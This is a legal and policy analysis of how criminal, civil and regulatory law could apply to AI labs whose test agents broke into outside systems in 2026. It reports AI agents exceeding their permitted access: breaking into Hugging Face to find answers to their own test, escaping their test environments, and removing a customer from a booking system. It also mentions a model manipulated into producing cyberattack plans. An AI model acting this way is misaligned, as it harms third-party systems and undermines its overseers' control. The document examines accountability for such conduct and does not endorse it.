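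The Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research tells federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges against people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. To qualify, researchers must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make that type of system safer. According to Insurance Journal, the policy would have helped Christian Sandvig, a University of Michigan professor who planned to use fake accounts to check whether online services discriminated against users.

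OpenAI would have trouble meeting those terms for the Hugging Face attack. It was testing its own models, not Hugging Face's security, and the agents broke in to look for answers to their test. OpenAI reported flaws its agents had found to the maker of the affected software and helped Hugging Face investigate, but good conduct afterwards does not change the purpose of the access. It is also hard to describe running the test without using available monitors as a way of avoiding harm. Harley Geiger of the security firm Rapid7 pointed out when the policy came out that even a lab that qualified could face state charges or a lawsuit from its victim, because the policy restrains only federal prosecutors.

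## A new federal crime compared with civil and regulatory enforcement

Senators Hawley and Murphy want to close the gap in the CFAA with their AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the law to punish labs for how they build and run agents, whether or not anyone intended a break-in. State and federal officials and the European Commission are turning to existing laws that let them act without proving intent.

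### What the Hawley-Murphy bill would punish

The bill sets different tests for operators, who run agents, and developers, who build them. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes the developer test similarly and adds that both tests carry criminal as well as civil liability.

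The two accounts differ on what an operator must know. In Mills's version the operator need only run the agent knowingly, but in 葉's the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause damage. OpenAI's staff knew they were running agents, but no published evidence suggests they knew the agents would damage anyone else's computers. If knowledge of the damage is required, the operator offence would add little to present law. The word "recklessly" is also awkward, because it seems to describe the agent, which has no state of mind in law. Roll Call reports that users would be liable for reckless deployment, which suggests that the sponsors mean the operator's own recklessness.

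The summaries of the bill mention no new prison terms. If the bill relies on those already in the CFAA, reckless damage would carry up to five years in prison for a first offence. According to 葉, both the US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute. States do not normally bring federal criminal charges, but Congress often lets them bring civil suits under federal statutes, so the bill may give them only civil powers.

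The bill is not close to becoming law, and accounts differ on whether it has been introduced. Hawley's press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, said that the senators had "announced" it. Graham called it introduced, while LaCasse reported only plans to introduce it. If it has not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

### How it would apply to the 2026 incidents

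The Constitution bars Congress from punishing conduct that was legal at the time, so the bill could not apply to the 2026 break-ins, though it could apply to a lab that made the same mistakes after the bill passed.

If the Hugging Face attack happened again, OpenAI would be both developer and operator. Like any lab that tests offensive capabilities, it would know that its models could hack, because the test measures how well they do so. For frontier labs, then, the developer offence would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI could defend turning off the attack filters and say that nobody knew about the flaws the agents used to escape. A jury might accept both points and still convict it for not using monitors that it already had. The operator offence would be harder to prove, because it would depend on how staff understood the alert of 27 June.

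Anthropic's staff were probably not reckless operators, because they say they thought their agents were offline. The developer offence is a bigger danger to the company, since Anthropic has named ordinary precautions that could have prevented the break-ins. Its contractor, Irregular, built the test environment but not the model, so Irregular would face only the operator offence, and only if it counted as an operator. Yet its engineers may have been best placed to notice the open connection.

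The bill could also cover very small incidents. Axios reported in August on an Australian man who wanted a place in an exercise class that was already full. His AI agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer to make room for him. If this happened in the United States, a prosecutor could ask whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable. Few people would want a criminal trial over something this minor, so Congress would need to set a minimum level of harm.

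### Objections to the bill

The developer offence could send someone to prison for negligence, because it covers a person who "should have known" what an agent could do, even if they didn't know. Federal law already punishes ordinary negligence with prison under the Clean Water Act, as in Hanousek's pipeline case. But that Act protects rivers, while the bill could apply to a break-in that takes up a few days of a company's staff time.

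According to 葉, Murphy replies that hacking is a crime and that executives should face punishment, possibly including jail, when their companies' agents do it. That is a good argument against treating executives more gently than other offenders, but it does not answer the objection, because hackers go to prison for breaking in on purpose. Congress could fine companies for negligence and reserve prison for people who were reckless.

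Labs could also argue that "reasonable safeguards" is too vague. A criminal law must give people fair warning of what it forbids, but courts have accepted similar wording. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to the criminal part of the Sherman Act, although the law left juries to decide whether a restraint of trade was unreasonable.

The practical problem is harder, because the labs' own idea of adequate safeguards changed within months. OpenAI tightened its rules in August and again in October. Jurors hearing a case two years after the test would know about the improvements made since, and might find it hard to judge the lab by what was normal at the time. A regulator could help by publishing a list of minimum safeguards and updating it often.

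Hawley would rather hold AI developers to product-liability standards, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). In many product cases, jurors compare the maker's design with a safer one it could have used. That comparison would work well if a lab had monitors but left them off, but it would help less with a flaw that nobody had discovered.

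The bill would be hardest on companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer cannot watch what users do with such a model or switch it off, and users can remove its safeguards. If a court decided that removable safeguards are not reasonable, no American company could release an open-weight model that was good at hacking without legal risk. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say help defenders and make AI more transparent. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks such models are more likely to do the opposite.

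American prosecutors would also struggle to reach Chinese developers such as Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 model a British security company manipulated into producing plans for cyberattacks. The law might therefore push open-weight development abroad without making dangerous models harder to get.

A start-up that adapts another company's model might also count as a developer, and it would have to judge its safeguards without a large lab's security staff. Hawley says liability would make AI companies take safety more seriously, and that applies equally to small firms, but a small firm may respond by avoiding the work altogether. Congress could exempt small firms, as Britain did when it limited its offence of failing to prevent fraud to large organisations.

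### An offence of failing to prevent harm

The British fraud offence is also the model for a proposal by Darryl Slabe, a researcher who helped introduce workplace manslaughter laws in Australia. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) suggests that prosecutors should have to prove only that a company developed and deployed an AI system and that the system caused harm above a set threshold. Deployment would include internal use. The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

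Slabe describes this as, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. The reversal matters because the company holds most of the evidence. Under Slabe's offence, OpenAI would risk conviction unless it explained why testing continued after the warnings in May. Only companies could be guilty, so an engineer who misread an alert would not go to prison.

The offence would probably survive a constitutional challenge if Congress drafted it carefully. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed states to make defendants prove a defence, but prosecutors must still prove every element of the crime. A lab could argue that carelessness is really an element of this offence, so the government should have to prove it.

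Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, would instead change the rule on corporate guilt so that an AI system's conduct counts as its company's conduct, much as an employee's does now. Slabe objects that this would ignore how good the company's safeguards were. A guilty state of mind might also be difficult to prove, because courts would have to infer it from patterns of harm. Slabe's proposed offence avoids this problem because it requires no proof of what the AI system or anyone else intended.

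Slabe nevertheless opposes strict criminal liability, under which even the most careful lab would be guilty. He thinks convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express, and might discourage useful research.

### California's lawsuit

The California Attorney General filed a civil suit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which requires no new offence. The state is seeking civil penalties, an injunction and "abatement", an order to remove the danger. It also named 100 unidentified defendants, a common device that lets it add people or companies later.

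The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state generally does not have to prove intent. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. California alleges more than 80 losses of control. If the court counted each as one violation, the maximum would be a little over $200,000.

However, the state also alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about its safeguards, and a court can count misleading statements separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, which had sent many misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants. OpenAI could therefore pay far more for its statements about the tests than for the tests.

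The nuisance claim rests on the argument that internet users should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from OpenAI's experiments. A public nuisance must interfere with a right the public shares, so OpenAI could reply that its agents broke into particular organisations, which can sue for their own losses. OpenAI's public defence is that every major lab has the same problem. This may help it argue that its practices were not unfair by industry standards, but it also supports the state's claim that the danger is widespread.

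### Federal and European regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

The ban on unfair or deceptive practices that Ohm suggested using treats a practice as unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Intent does not matter. A lab might argue that the victims were companies and government agencies, not consumers. The FTC would have an easier case if it could show that a lab had exaggerated its safeguards to customers.

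The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first unfair or deceptive practice. It obtains an order that typically lasts 20 years, and can seek more than $50,000 for each later breach. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier order. The order must be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that told a medical laboratory to adopt a "reasonable" data-security programme, because the company could not tell what it had to do.

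The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December 2026. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion. An American court could fine the same lab at most $40 million for a crime that cost its victims $20 million, unless the lab had gained more than $20 million from the crime.

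The Commission must first show that the Act applies. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers the labs' tests. That argument is stronger for an experimental model than for one already on sale in Europe.

The White House's new Super Intelligence Force also told AI companies in October to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that delays "will not be tolerated", according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The warning will have little effect unless an agency with legal powers acts on it.

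Congress is considering bills that would strengthen regulatory enforcement. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the federal government order a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for violations, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu. At the maximum rate, two days of penalties would equal the $40 million criminal fine. A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports and independent audits, Slabe notes.

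### Strict liability and exemptions

Strict liability could make it easier for victims to recover damages, because they would not have to prove that a lab was careless, but Ohm's version would cover only the gravest harms. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that the bill would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The act could therefore help a company that lost only data and staff time, but Ohm's rule probably would not.

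LawAI, a think tank, recommends holding AI developers strictly liable when someone uses their models to attack critical infrastructure or to cause harm with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It worries that courts may otherwise blame only the criminal who misused the model, and that person often has no money to pay the victims. Strict liability would make the developer pay, since it has more money and more power to prevent the attack.

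Strict liability could also change what labs choose to investigate. *We should push for no fault liability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that negligence law can discourage a lab from studying a model's dangers, because its findings may later show that it ignored a known risk. Under strict liability, fault would not matter, so those findings could not make the lab's legal position worse. This seems right for research done before a test. But a lab that searches old logs and finds a break-in its victim never noticed may expose itself to a claim under either rule. Strict liability would therefore work better alongside a duty to report.

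Senators Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced a civil bill, the AI LEAD Act, in 2025. It would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product-liability claims, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

Some AI companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they can agree to slow down together without being accused of collusion. LaCasse reports that Hawley rejected the idea at the September hearing. An antitrust exemption would not protect a lab from a hacking victim's lawsuit, so it is much narrower than the exemption from liability that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the labs want.

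Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that existing liability law will do more to keep AI safe than new rules would. Their argument depends on that law covering what AI agents do. Stanciuc reports that the law professor Gabriel Weil fears nobody might be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Leaving the law as it is could therefore partly exempt labs without a vote in Congress.

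### How the routes compare

The table covers a break-in that nobody at the lab intended.

| Route | Mental element | Burden of proof | Speed | Maximum sanction | Power to order changes | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA charge today | Intentional access for most offences | Beyond reasonable doubt | Usually years | Prison; company fine of $500,000 or twice the gain or loss | Yes, through probation or a DPA | Yes |
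| Hawley-Murphy bill | Operator: recklessness, perhaps knowledge; developer: negligence | Beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction | Future incidents only | Probably as in the CFAA | Probably the same | Yes |
| Failure-to-prevent offence | None, but reasonable precautions are a defence | Prosecutors prove harm beyond reasonable doubt; company proves precautions on the balance of probabilities | Future incidents only | For Congress to set | Yes, through probation | No |
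| California's suit | Generally none for unfair competition | More likely than not | Filed four months after the attack | $2,500 per violation, plus the cost of abatement | Yes | Yes, if the state adds them |
| FTC action | None | More likely than not | Often a year or more | Usually an order first, then over $50,000 per breach | Yes | Yes |
| European Commission | Negligence or intention for a fine | Commission decides; courts can review | No formal case by 4 December | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, including limits on sale | No |
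| Strict-liability suit | None | More likely than not | Often years | Compensation for the full loss | Sometimes | Rarely |

Civil regulators can impose orders on executives as well as companies. In 2023 the FTC finalised an order against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company that had failed to protect customers' data, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. The order requires Rellas to set up a security programme at certain companies he may run in future. A similar order could still bind a lab's head of testing after a move to another employer, which a fine on the lab would not do.

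### What a criminal case would add

Slabe argues that, unlike damages, a conviction publicly condemns the company, can support an order to withdraw a model, and can put the company on probation with a supervised compliance programme. The last two are less distinctive because California's court and the FTC can also order a company to change its practices. Condemnation is harder to replace because a company can settle a civil suit without admitting anything, whereas pleading guilty means admitting to a crime. Only a criminal court can send a manager to prison.

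Prosecutors also have stronger ways to get evidence, including offering witnesses immunity and obtaining search warrants. Federal agents with a warrant could seize the originals of messages that California says it received only redacted, but they would first have to persuade a judge that someone had probably committed a crime.

A conviction could help victims who do not want to sue. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Federal judges must generally order people and companies convicted of property crimes to compensate their victims, whether or not the victims sue.

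But a prosecution could also hinder the civil cases. Employees who feared charges could invoke their Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination and refuse to testify in California's suit. OpenAI has no such right, but judges sometimes pause a civil case until a related criminal one is over. A CFAA prosecution with little chance of success could therefore delay the injunction California wants, while OpenAI continued to decide for itself how to run its tests.
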